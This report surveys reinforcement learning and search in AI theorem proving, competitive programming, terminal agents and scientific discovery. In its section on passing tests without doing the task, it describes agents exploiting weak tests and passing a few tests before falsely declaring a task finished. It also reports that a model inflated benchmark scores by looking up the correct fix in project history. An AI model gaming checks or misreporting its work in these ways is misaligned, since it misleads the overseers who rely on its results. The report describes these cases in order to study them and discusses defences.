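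These costs exclude failed searches. Including them raises h1's average to $138, but there is no matching figure for Nexus. The full agent's $317 also excludes the cost of running AlphaProof, which Tsoukalas and colleagues put at about $60 per problem.

The table omits problem 125, on which the full agent succeeded in half of its attempts and h1 failed in all 16. Over all six problems, a single attempt succeeds 71.7% of the time for the full agent, 68.8% for h1 and 35.7% for the basic agent. With three attempts, h1's rate rises to 79.7%. So h1 was cheaper on the five problems in the table, but the results for all six are too mixed to say that the simple loop beat the full system.

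For h1 itself, extending one attempt was sometimes more cost-effective than starting several. With failures included, one long attempt cost $138, while three parallel attempts cost $202 to reach the same success rate. At larger budgets, however, repeated attempts solved more. During a long attempt, h1 can abandon an approach and keep what it has learned, but starting afresh frees it from earlier mistakes.

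### What a simple loop needs

h1 has no built-in search, but its design makes a large difference. Moalla and colleagues tested variations of the design, using Gemini 3 Flash on 100 PutnamBench problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam. Each result comes from a single run.

| Version of h1 | PutnamBench sample | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|
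| All tools | 69 | 63 |
| Editing and compiling only | 49 | 49 |
| Summary after every turn | 50 | 39 |
| Summary after 10 turns | 72 | 65 |
| Summary after 200 turns | 60 | 52 |

Any one of the search tools, or the code-testing tool, recovered most of the loss in the second row. Frequent summaries discard useful context, and they cost more because the model must reprocess material that the provider would otherwise have stored at a discount. Very long sessions cost little per turn, but the model performs worse in them.

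The harness also has to keep the model from stopping too early. Claude Code, a general programming agent, solved 63 of the FATE-X problems with Claude Opus 4.8. Adding h1's prompt and Lean tools raised that to 73, and h1 itself solved 83 with the same model. Part of the difference is that Claude Code lets the model stop after a rejected proof, whereas h1 starts another round. On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions, including not to give up just because a problem is open, did better than six attempts with a one-line prompt.

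AxProverBase, another simple loop, rewrites the entire proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 limit, it solved 18 problems in the PutnamBench sample, compared with 69 for h1. The gap between these two simple loops is much larger than the gap between h1 and any of the structured systems.

### Where structure stayed ahead

Moalla and colleagues found two problems, out of 707, on which a structured system clearly did better with the same model. One is Erdős 125. All 16 of h1's attempts ended in Lean timeouts that the harness could not recover from, so they are better evidence about its connection to Lean than about search. The basic Nexus agent provides better evidence about search. Ten independent copies of it solved the problem only 10% of the time, compared with 50% for the ten cooperating copies in the full agent.

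The other exception is a theorem in group theory. The prover MerLean, using Claude Opus 4.7, split it into 32 smaller claims and proved it in a little over three hours. With the same model, h1 failed eleven times at a total cost of about $6,000. h1 later proved the theorem with GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits Moalla and colleagues' view that newer models take over the planning that designers used to build in, though one theorem is weak evidence.

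Structure can also save time. Numina-Lean-Agent and h1 both solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. Numina took 65 hours in total, using three models and a special procedure for the hardest problem, while h1 took 161 hours using only GPT-5.2. Running h1 cost $565, and Numina had a spending limit of $1,800.

### Eureka and cheap proofs

The loop also works with a much cheaper model. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with downloadable weights, without further training. By November 2026, the service had solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems at an average cost of $0.17 each, including failed attempts. That is about one-fiftieth of the cost of h1 with GPT-5.5. The difference in token prices is large enough to explain the gap, so the lower cost doesn't show that Eureka has the better harness.

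If a run fails, Eureka starts a new conversation from the saved file and the model's notes. Across eight benchmarks, including program verification and graduate probability, Eureka proved 83.4% of 2,012 entries on the first attempt and 94.2% after restarts. On 24 olympiad and Putnam problems, it solved 5 in the first recorded runs and a total of 22 after later runs. The team did not test whether restarting works better than continuing the first conversation.

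Eureka records the model's full reasoning, so readers can see how the model searches without instructions on how to do it. In mathematics, 24% of the turns in the first tenth of a run contained more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with under 2% in the last tenth. The model does most of its planning early and then tests steps in Lean. One of its tools can save a proof state and branch from it, as a tree search requires, but the model mostly ran batches of checks and one-off tests that saved nothing.

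### Structure, computation and training

In these comparisons, a strong model could usually do without a hand-built search, but it still needed a lot of test-time compute. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 22.2% of the *Formal Conjectures* sample in one answer, 66% in h1 with a $25 limit and 73% with a $150 limit. The model now makes the choices that tree search used to handle, such as when to abandon an approach. It can continue for so long because Lean checks proofs exactly. A weaker checker would accept a wrong proof in many of these runs and end them.

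The experiments also test search only at answer time. AlphaZero used search during training too, to produce targets for its network, but none of these teams retrained a language model to see whether tree search would help with training. DeepSeek's failed attempt with R1 is more relevant to that question.

RL is also still part of the method, because the models in these loops are reasoning models that developers have already trained with RL. Eureka adds no task-specific training of its own, but DeepSeek may have trained the model on Lean proofs.

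### The large results of 2026

Number 728 was the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Aristotle, which uses tree search, produced the final formal proof on 6 January, working from a response by GPT-5.2 Pro. Later results came mostly from general models. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's internal Astra model with ten results on longstanding problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. Earlier, in May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified that proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

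OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations used far more than a single loop. By OpenAI's account, which Moalla and colleagues cite, about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is equivalent to one agent working for about 100 years. Moalla and colleagues point out that h1 works on a single file and has no way for agents to share intermediate results, so its success on competition problems doesn't show how to organise work on this scale.

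In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved human guidance, so it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

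Less famous problems have also been solved. *Formal Conjectures* includes a fixed set of 100 open statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus solved none of them in early runs on modest budgets, but the maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved, 13 of them with a formal proof. The answers to three of the 17 were already in the literature. The maintainers credit both AI agents and community efforts, so the count does not measure AI's work alone, and it does not show how often AI fails. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating a similar figure, 13 out of 700 Erdős problems, as a success rate, because the 13 include answers that the AI found in existing papers.

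Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this progress came from RL. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough about how they trained their internal models to separate RL's effect from that of larger base models, better data or more computation per problem. Even comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with its smaller relatives doesn't isolate RL, because the models differ in several of these ways at once. In pass@k experiments by Yue and colleagues, base models caught up with their RL-trained versions when given many attempts. That raises further doubt about RL's contribution here, because Lean makes many attempts useful. But a base model may be unable to use tools and learn from errors over hundreds of turns. A direct test would run the same model, before and after RL, in the same loop with the same budget.

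## Programming, where tests supply the reward

To use RL for programming, developers treat the program as the action and a set of tests as the verifier. The model reads a task and writes a program, and a computer runs it on the test inputs. The reward is typically 1 if every output is right and 0 otherwise. An algorithm such as GRPO then compares several programs for the same task. Unlike a Lean proof, which covers every case, tests cover only the cases that someone included.

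### What passing a test shows

Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises leap years, and it produces this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it would pass any number of tests drawn from those years. It is wrong for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The function gets three years wrong in each 400-year calendar cycle, so a test on one random year from the cycle has a 0.75% chance of exposing the mistake, and a hundred such tests have a 47% chance of missing it.

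One could state in Lean that the function agrees with the calendar rule for every year. That statement is false, so Lean would reject any attempted proof. But someone must first formally specify what the program should do, which is easy for leap years and very hard for a website. Tests need only examples of correct behaviour. They can also enforce speed. Programming contests use large inputs and a time limit to reject algorithms that are correct but too slow.

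Tests can also fail a correct program, for instance by requiring an exact error message that the task never mentioned. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) prepared 22,000 contest problems for training, keeping a problem only if known correct programs got the expected score and known incorrect ones failed. They also ran newly generated programs to find faults that the known programs had not revealed.

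### From a million samples to a general agent

DeepMind's AlphaCode, introduced in February 2022, sampled up to a million programs for a problem, filtered them, and grouped the remaining programs by behaviour so that its 10 submissions would not all be versions of the same idea. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) puts it at about the level of the median competitor on Codeforces, a programming contest website.

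OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this kind of hand-designed strategy with a later model that did without one. The older system, o1-ioi, was OpenAI's o1 with further RL on programming. It competed at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students in which each problem has several subtasks worth partial credit. Its strategy had four steps:

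1. Sample 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write 256 random test inputs, and group the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting fifty of its programs at random would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The samples therefore contained enough good programs for a gold medal, but the strategy did not select them.

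OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general reasoning model. It sampled 1,024 programs per problem from a single prompt and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. They scored 395.64. The Codeforces ratings show the contribution of each step more finely:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 |
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, after further RL on programming | 1,807 |
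| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi with its full strategy | 2,214 |
| o3 without a programming-specific strategy | 2,724 |

The simple filter added 285 points and the rest of the strategy added 122, while switching to o3 added 510. During its reasoning, o3 often wrote a slow but obviously correct program and compared its outputs with those of the faster program it would submit. It had learned to build its own verifier, similar to what the designers of o1-ioi had built by hand.

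OpenAI concludes that large-scale RL can replace hand-designed strategies. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because o3 also had newer training data and OpenAI did not report a run of o3 with the old strategy. Choosing 50 programs out of 1,024 by the compute they used is also a hand-designed selection rule, though a very simple one. Hand-designed selection also remained useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used sampling, grouping and ranking to bring gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems.

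General models kept improving at contests. At the 2025 IOI, an ensemble of OpenAI models, none trained for the event, finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main university contest, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last one. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Gemini solved 10. ICPC has scheduled the next finals, the 2026 edition, for April 2027.

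At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). It scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI researcher described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more test-time compute. The system took about three hours to solve one of the hardest problems.

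In a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had each scored 100% on three years of IOI problems by 29 October 2026 (*IOI*, 2026). Each model worked in OpenCode, a general programming agent, where it could write and run its own tests. It received no score until it had finished, so it had less feedback than a human contestant. The 2026 problems came out after the models' training, so memorization can't explain the scores on that year's set. As with Lean, the strongest models no longer need a purpose-built search to solve problems at this level.

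### How much came from RL

None of those results separates the effect of RL from that of the rest of a model's training. Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA measured each stage for a small model that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate 1.2 million solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then trained it with RL. At answer time they added GenCorrect, which runs for five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the system submits 10 that differ as much as possible. The next round starts from the subtask scores and three of the earlier programs.

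| Stage | Points on the 2025 IOI problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 130 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 280 |
| After RL | 291 |
| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 |

The gold-medal threshold was 438.3 points. Imitation added 150 points and reinforcement learning added 11, both measured on a single attempt. Search added another 177, using up to 1,000 programs and 50 submissions per problem.

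RL's share was small partly because the run was short. Ficek and colleagues selected the checkpoint from step 39, by which point the model had written about 40,000 programs, at 1,024 per step. DeepSeek generated about 5.3 million answers to train R1-Zero. The model was also trained to imitate a reasoning model, and probably picked up abilities that RL had produced in that model. Without any imitation, 30 steps of RL raised the original model's score only from 21.7% to 24.9% of the available points. Ficek and colleagues suggest that long answers contributed to the modest gains. An answer could run to 255,000 tokens but earned only one reward, at the end, which makes it hard to determine which parts of the answer contributed to the result.

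Partial credit made the search more useful. On the IOI problems, GenCorrect raised the small model's score from 361 points after the first round to 468 after the fifth, and a much larger model's from 344 to 502. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where a program either passes or fails, both models gained less than one problem out of 12, and their scores soon levelled off.

A version of the larger model then attempted the 2026 IOI problems during the contest, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants. It scored 535.4. The top human score was 498.27, a figure that Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it. The model used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips at once, so it and the contestants did not have equal resources.

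For the live run, the team added a final round in which the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem and ranked them using test inputs it had generated. Five later runs of the ordinary procedure averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the extra round may have made no difference. This model had no RL stage of its own for programming, but it started from a checkpoint that NVIDIA had already trained with RLVR.

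### Working in a real code base

A contest program is usually one file that solves a precisely stated problem. A software agent has to find the relevant files in a large project, change them without breaking anything else, and decide when it has finished.

AI developers turn a software project's past bug fixes into training tasks. They give the agent the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and check its work with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Each task needs a working copy of the project with all its dependencies, which makes these environments expensive to build and run. SWE-RL, a 2025 project from Meta, avoided this expense by rewarding a fix according to how closely its text matched the one the project's developers had made, but this penalises correct fixes that are written differently.

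SWE-bench is a benchmark built from such bug reports. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* lists three faults in it: some correct solutions failed, some task descriptions left out requirements, and some tests were too specific. OpenAI therefore had people check a subset of 500 tasks. On this subset, o1 solved 8.6 percentage points more than the earlier o1-preview, and o3 solved 22.8 points more than o1. OpenAI used no special search strategy here, though each model had up to five tries to produce a patch. These gains suggest that the improvement at contests extended to ordinary software work, although OpenAI does not say how much software work the models' RL included.

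More recent scores are higher, but some are inflated because agents look up the correct fix in the project history, as GPT-5.6-sol did when Sun and colleagues tested it.

Long tasks make credit assignment harder still, because GRPO also rewards the wasted steps in a successful run, such as a command repeated three times for no reason. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) makes a small correction for this. Its agents type commands into a computer's terminal, for up to 64 turns in the evaluations. If both a command and its output closely resemble those of an earlier turn, the training subtracts 0.05 from the later turn's advantage. If two of eight runs succeed, a repeated command in one of those two would get +1.68 instead of +1.73.

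This penalty improved the agents' average score. Rewarding agents for checking their work before declaring a task finished made them check more often but brought no further improvement, even though checking was one of the best predictors of success. Agents may have been more likely to check when they were already about to succeed.

### Unfamiliar terminal tasks

River, a training recipe by Yao and colleagues, combines this penalty with careful selection of environments. They applied it to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model's average score on four terminal benchmarks rose from 5.7% to 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 19.4% after RL. RL added about as much as supervised fine-tuning did, unlike in NVIDIA's contest experiments. The agent was still weak by current standards. It solved 9.7% of Terminal-Bench v2.1, while GPT-5.6-sol solved most of the Terminal-Bench tasks in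 Sun and colleagues' tests.

To see whether the gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks, the researchers divided their environments into eight domains and ran RL on only some of them. They then tested the agents on about 300 held-out tasks from all eight. The two-domain run used only debugging and systems tasks, so the last three columns show results in domains it was not trained on.

| Domains used in RL | All held-out tasks | Data | Graph | Numerical |
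|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 29.2% | 28.1% | 45.5% |
| Two | 49.2% | 47.7% | 53.1% | 57.6% |
| All eight | 53.9% | 56.9% | 68.8% | 69.7% |

Training on two domains raised the score by 16.9 points, compared with 21.5 points for training on all eight. The two-domain run had only about 800 environments, while the full set had more than 3,000, so some of the difference may come from less practice rather than less variety. Training on four domains matched the full set, with a score of 53.6%.

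This is good evidence that skills transfer between domains, but the domains were similar. All the tasks came from one synthetic collection, and the agent typed commands into the same kind of terminal throughout. The four outside benchmarks are a harder test of transfer, and RL improved the scores there too.

Yao and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns individual skills, such as searching files or installing packages, before RL, and that RL then improves habits that are useful in any domain, such as exploring before acting and abandoning an approach that isn't working. They had GPT-5.4 record which of 60 skills appeared in each run. Skills that tended to appear together before RL still did so afterwards (a correlation of 0.83), but the agent combined them differently on particular tasks. The agent's habits also predicted success much better than the skills it used did.

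The analysis records whether a skill appeared, not how well the agent performed it. RL could have made the agent better at searching files without changing how often it searched them, and the results would look much the same.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can exploit a weak test by passing it without completing the task. Yao and colleagues audited TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 synthetic terminal environments, and found that more than 60% had at least one fault, such as a weak test or a mismatch between the test and the instructions. They also cite *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of 331 exploitable environments and 3,632 runs in which agents exploited them. These runs show that agents find such faults, but the dataset doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary work.

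The reward formula can also create a loophole. In an early experiment with another collection, Yao and colleagues gave half the reward for the share of tests passed and the other half only if all the tests passed. An agent that passed six tests out of ten earned 0.3, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would have given it 0. Partial credit can help training when no run succeeds completely, but the agents learned to pass some tests and then say they had finished. Their training reward and scores on similar tasks rose, while their scores on outside benchmarks fell.

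The tests in that collection were also unfiltered, so the formula may not have been the only cause. When the researchers started with a model trained to imitate a larger and more varied set of examples, RL improved the outside scores even with partial credit. They suggest that a model that can do the tasks properly is less likely to learn a shortcut.

Evaluators can close some loopholes by separating the agent from the grader. In its IOI benchmark, Vals AI withholds the official tests until the attempt is over, copies the finished program into a fresh directory for grading, and confirms that the grading files have not changed. A program that passes can still be wrong on inputs the official tests leave out.

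Better tests also appear to improve training. Yao and colleagues removed the TMax environments that failed their audit, and then those that GPT-5.4 could not solve in two attempts, which left about 3,500. They repeated TMax's training using only these environments on four Qwen models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The gains from RL were on average 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another than the gains from training on the full collection.

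Stricter tests may not account for all of this. The second filter also removed tasks that were too hard to learn from. The TMax scores came from that project's own report, and the two teams ran their environments on different infrastructure. Training on an equally large random sample of the solvable environments, including those with faulty tests, would show how much the audit contributed.

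## Algorithm design and natural science

A computer can check a new way of multiplying matrices exactly and almost instantly, while measuring how much protein a chemical mixture produces takes about a day, and repeated measurements disagree. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, similarly contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Scientific uses of RL and search range between these extremes.

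### Matrix multiplication as a game

The usual way of multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven but needs more additions. A program can divide a large matrix into blocks and apply his method to the blocks, then to the blocks within them, so the savings compound at each level.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. Their system, AlphaTensor, plays it with an extended version of AlphaZero's algorithm. The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers (a tensor) that records which products go into each entry of the answer. For two-by-two matrices with entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, the top left entry of the answer is c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, so the grid has a 1 at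 (a₁, b₁, c₁) and at (a₂, b₃, c₁). The full grid has eight 1s, two for each entry of the answer, and 0s in the other 56 positions.

In each move, the player chooses a combination of the a's, a combination of the b's, and the entries of the answer that will include their product. The program subtracts the corresponding pattern from the grid. When every position in the grid is 0, the moves form a correct method that uses one multiplication per move. The player receives a reward of −1 for each move, and if the game reaches the move limit before then, an extra penalty based on what is left in the grid.

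The usual method clears one of the grid's 1s per move, so it takes eight moves. One of Strassen's seven multiplications is (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), which he adds to both c₁ and c₄. This move changes eight positions. Two go from 1 to 0 and six go from 0 to −1, so the grid now has 12 nonzero positions instead of 8. A player who tried to reduce the number of nonzero positions with every move would reject this one, although it begins a shorter solution. AlphaTensor's value function has to learn to recognise such positions.

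The game has exact rules, and a program can replay it quickly, but it lacks two things that AlphaZero relied on: a short list of moves and an opponent to set the level of difficulty. Most versions of interest have more than 10¹² possible moves, so AlphaTensor samples moves from its network, much as a Lean prover samples tactics. Fawzi and colleagues partly made up for the missing opponent by choosing random moves and working backwards to the grid that those moves solve. The network learned to imitate these solutions while also playing the real game. Combining the two worked much better than either alone, even though the random grids have different properties from the real ones.

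Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by applying Strassen's method twice takes 7² = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Applied repeatedly to 4,096×4,096 matrices, this method needs 22% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76, but it did not get below 49 for 4×4 matrices.

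Fawzi and colleagues also added the measured running time on a particular chip to the reward, and the system found algorithms that ran faster on that chip than human-designed ones. The loop of search and learning worked with a new game and then with a new reward, so this is a clear case of method transfer. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) reports that training took a week on 64 TPUs and that Fawzi and colleagues gave no estimate of how long the trained system must run to find an algorithm.

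### Evolving programs without training

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve leave out the training. A language model repeatedly edits programs, and a scoring function determines which edits are worth building on. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Choose an earlier program to improve, along with others that may provide ideas.
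2. Give the language model these programs and their scores, and ask it for edits.
3. Run the edited program and score it.
4. Store the program and its score for later rounds.

These systems keep the language model's weights fixed during the search, so they are better evidence about search than about RL. Any RL used to train the model happened before the search began. TTT-Discover adds weight updates to this kind of search.

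FunSearch edits a single function of up to 20 lines and uses millions of samples from a small language model. Larger models did not improve its results. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples, and performs better with a stronger language model.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve started with a standard numerical optimiser and evolved it into a better program for finding multiplication methods. After 15 successful edits, that program found a method for 4×4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications and works for real and complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 were already known, but they do not work on matrices split into blocks. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes. In ordinary arithmetic, this general program search did better than a system that researchers had built and trained for the problem, although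 AlphaEvolve came three years later and the two were not compared using equal computation.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems where the goal is to find an object with the best possible score. It matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the matched results may already be optimal. Some improvements were tiny, such as a change in the sixth decimal place for Erdős's minimum overlap problem.

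*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that used models with downloadable weights to match or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Results of this kind therefore don't depend on Google's own models.

People still have to write the scoring function, which can be hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. A score can be exact and still leave out something the researcher cares about. Scoring one program can take from a few seconds to about 100 hours of computing, but Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments.

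### Scores from simulators and learned models

Chemists often plan how to make a molecule by working backwards. They look for a reaction that would produce it from simpler molecules, then do the same for each of those, until everything left is something they can buy. *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (2017), by Marwin Segler and colleagues, treats this as a tree search, with the target molecule as the root and each backward reaction as a move.

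*Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) explains that three neural networks guide the search. One proposes promising reactions, another picks reactions for quick trial runs to the end of a plan, and the third rejects reactions that are unlikely to work. The trial runs use 17,134 reaction rules, each of which appeared at least 50 times in the literature before 2015. Segler and colleagues reported that their program found routes for almost twice as many molecules as a traditional search and was 30 times faster.

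The networks learned from published reactions rather than from the program's own searches, so this system uses AlphaZero's kind of search without its RL. Unlike a Lean prover, it also has no exact check on the finished plan. If each step independently has a 90% chance of working in the laboratory, a ten-step route has only about a 35% chance of working.

Fusion plasma control, by contrast, uses RL but leaves almost no time for search. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Some instabilities grow within milliseconds, so the controller must adjust the magnetic coils continually. According to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Jonas Degrave and colleagues introduced an RL controller in 2022 that turns raw magnetic measurements directly into commands. The 2025 paper applies this approach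 to DIII-D, an American tokamak, with a controller trained in a simulator that models both the magnetic fields and the state of the plasma.

Early RL controllers for tokamaks were less accurate than conventional ones in some respects and slow to train for new tasks. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports that, in simulation, the accuracy of the plasma's shape improved by up to 65%. It also reports that training time fell to a third or less. Experiments on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland, confirmed the simulated results. Such experiments test the simulator independently, whereas most learned scores have no independent test.

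The evidence on chip design is more disputed. AlphaChip, a Google system introduced in 2020, uses RL to arrange blocks of circuitry on a chip. Its reward is a quick estimate of layout quality based on the length and crowding of the wires, because fully evaluating a layout takes far longer. In a *Nature* paper, the developers described its layouts as superhuman. An invited paper at ISPD, a chip-design conference, questioned their claims in 2023.

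In their reply, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, who worked on AlphaChip, argue that the critics did not run the published method. They make four objections:

- The critics skipped pre-training, so the system could not learn from earlier chips.
- They used one-twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors.
- They stopped training before the results had levelled off.
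- Their test cases did not resemble modern chips.

The first objection is serious because learning from earlier chips is central to how AlphaChip is supposed to work. A test without pre-training is therefore weak evidence about how the full system performs. Goldie and colleagues also point out that Alphabet uses AlphaChip's layouts in its most advanced chips. That is good evidence that the layouts are usable, but it doesn't show that RL beats other methods given the same computation and care. Settling the question would require comparing a fully pre-trained AlphaChip with equally well-tuned competitors on modern chips.

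### A reasoning model for chemistry

Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, applied RLVR to a general language model with 24 billion parameters. The result, ether0, reasons in ordinary language and answers with a molecule or reaction written as text. Its 640,730 training problems cover 375 tasks, with several kinds of score:

| Task | Problems | What determines the score |
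|---|---|---|
| Turn a chemical name into a structure | 74,994 | A program checks the structure |
| Predict a reaction's main product | 61,205 | An exact match with the recorded product |
| Work out a natural molecule's structure | 74,164 | A similarity of at least 0.7 to the known molecule |
| Change a molecule's solubility | 115,977 | A learned model predicts solubility, and a program checks the other constraints |
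| Propose a reaction that makes a given molecule | 67,252 | A catalogue of purchasable chemicals, and a learned model that predicts the product |
| Choose a molecule by scent, toxicity or another property | 15,849 | Multiple-choice answers based on experiments |

DeepSeek-R1 solved under 1% of the problems in many of these tasks, so RL would have had few successes to reinforce. The researchers first trained their model on 14,021 shortened examples of R1's reasoning, including examples with wrong answers, so that it would reason about molecules. They then used GRPO to train seven specialist models on separate groups of tasks. They trained the final model on the specialists' correct answers and then ran another round of GRPO on all the tasks, which took four days on 384 graphics processors.

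On held-out problems, ether0 beat the general models, the chemistry models and four human contractors in every open-ended category. It gained less on multiple-choice questions, where it scored 50.1% against 52.2% for OpenAI's o1. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks suit RL better because many have several right answers, so the model can explore without memorising one. The training data also included far more open-ended problems than multiple-choice questions.

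ether0 needed surprisingly little chemical data, predicting 70% of reaction products correctly after 46,000 training examples. Molecular Transformer, a specialised network trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, got 64.1% on the same test, and stayed below 30% when the researchers retrained it on their smaller dataset. But ether0 started from a language model that had already been trained on a lot of text, so its advantage isn't due to RL alone.

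Molecular Transformer also scores the reactions that ether0 proposes, so the reward on that task depends partly on a model that wrongly predicts about a third of the products on another ether0 task. The solubility score is also a prediction, and a high success rate on the solubility task therefore does not establish that the new molecules would dissolve better in the laboratory.

Training also produced some answers that met the formal requirements but contained undesirable chemical groups. Narayanan and colleagues removed these answers from the examples and added a bonus for molecule quality late in training. Reasoning helped most on tasks such as building a molecule with a given formula, and had no clear benefit when the model changed a molecule's solubility or completed a partial structure. The intensive RL left the model unable to hold a conversation. The researchers expect it to do poorly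 on inorganic chemistry, which its training mostly left out.

They left tool use to future work. By 2026, general models were doing scientific design by operating specialised tools. In August, Anthropic published a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview designed small proteins meant to bind to larger ones. The models ran existing design programs and ranked the results with networks that predict how proteins fit together. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs bound, and that 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound to them.

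Claude had selected all 1,320 designs itself, and nearly three-quarters of them failed the physical test. That is still a useful success rate when a researcher needs only one binder per target. The laboratories measured the final designs and did not send results back for another round. The overall rate doesn't separate Claude's judgement from the quality of the tools it used. AlphaFold, the best-known protein-structure predictor, learned from known structures by supervised learning, although it often appears in accounts of RL's scientific successes.

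### Letting a laboratory keep score

In *closed-loop* experiments, the system receives the measurements from each round before it designs the next. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* gives the most detailed account. Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robot laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a fluorescent test protein as cheaply as possible, using the contents of broken-up bacteria, known as lysate, instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the amounts of the other ingredients. A program checked that each design was physically possible, robots mixed and measured the reactions, and the results went back to GPT-5.

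Six rounds took six months and used 480 plates, each with room for 78 different mixtures:

| Round | Plates | Main changes by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Adjusted the ingredient solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately |
| 2 | 32 | None reported |
| 3 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
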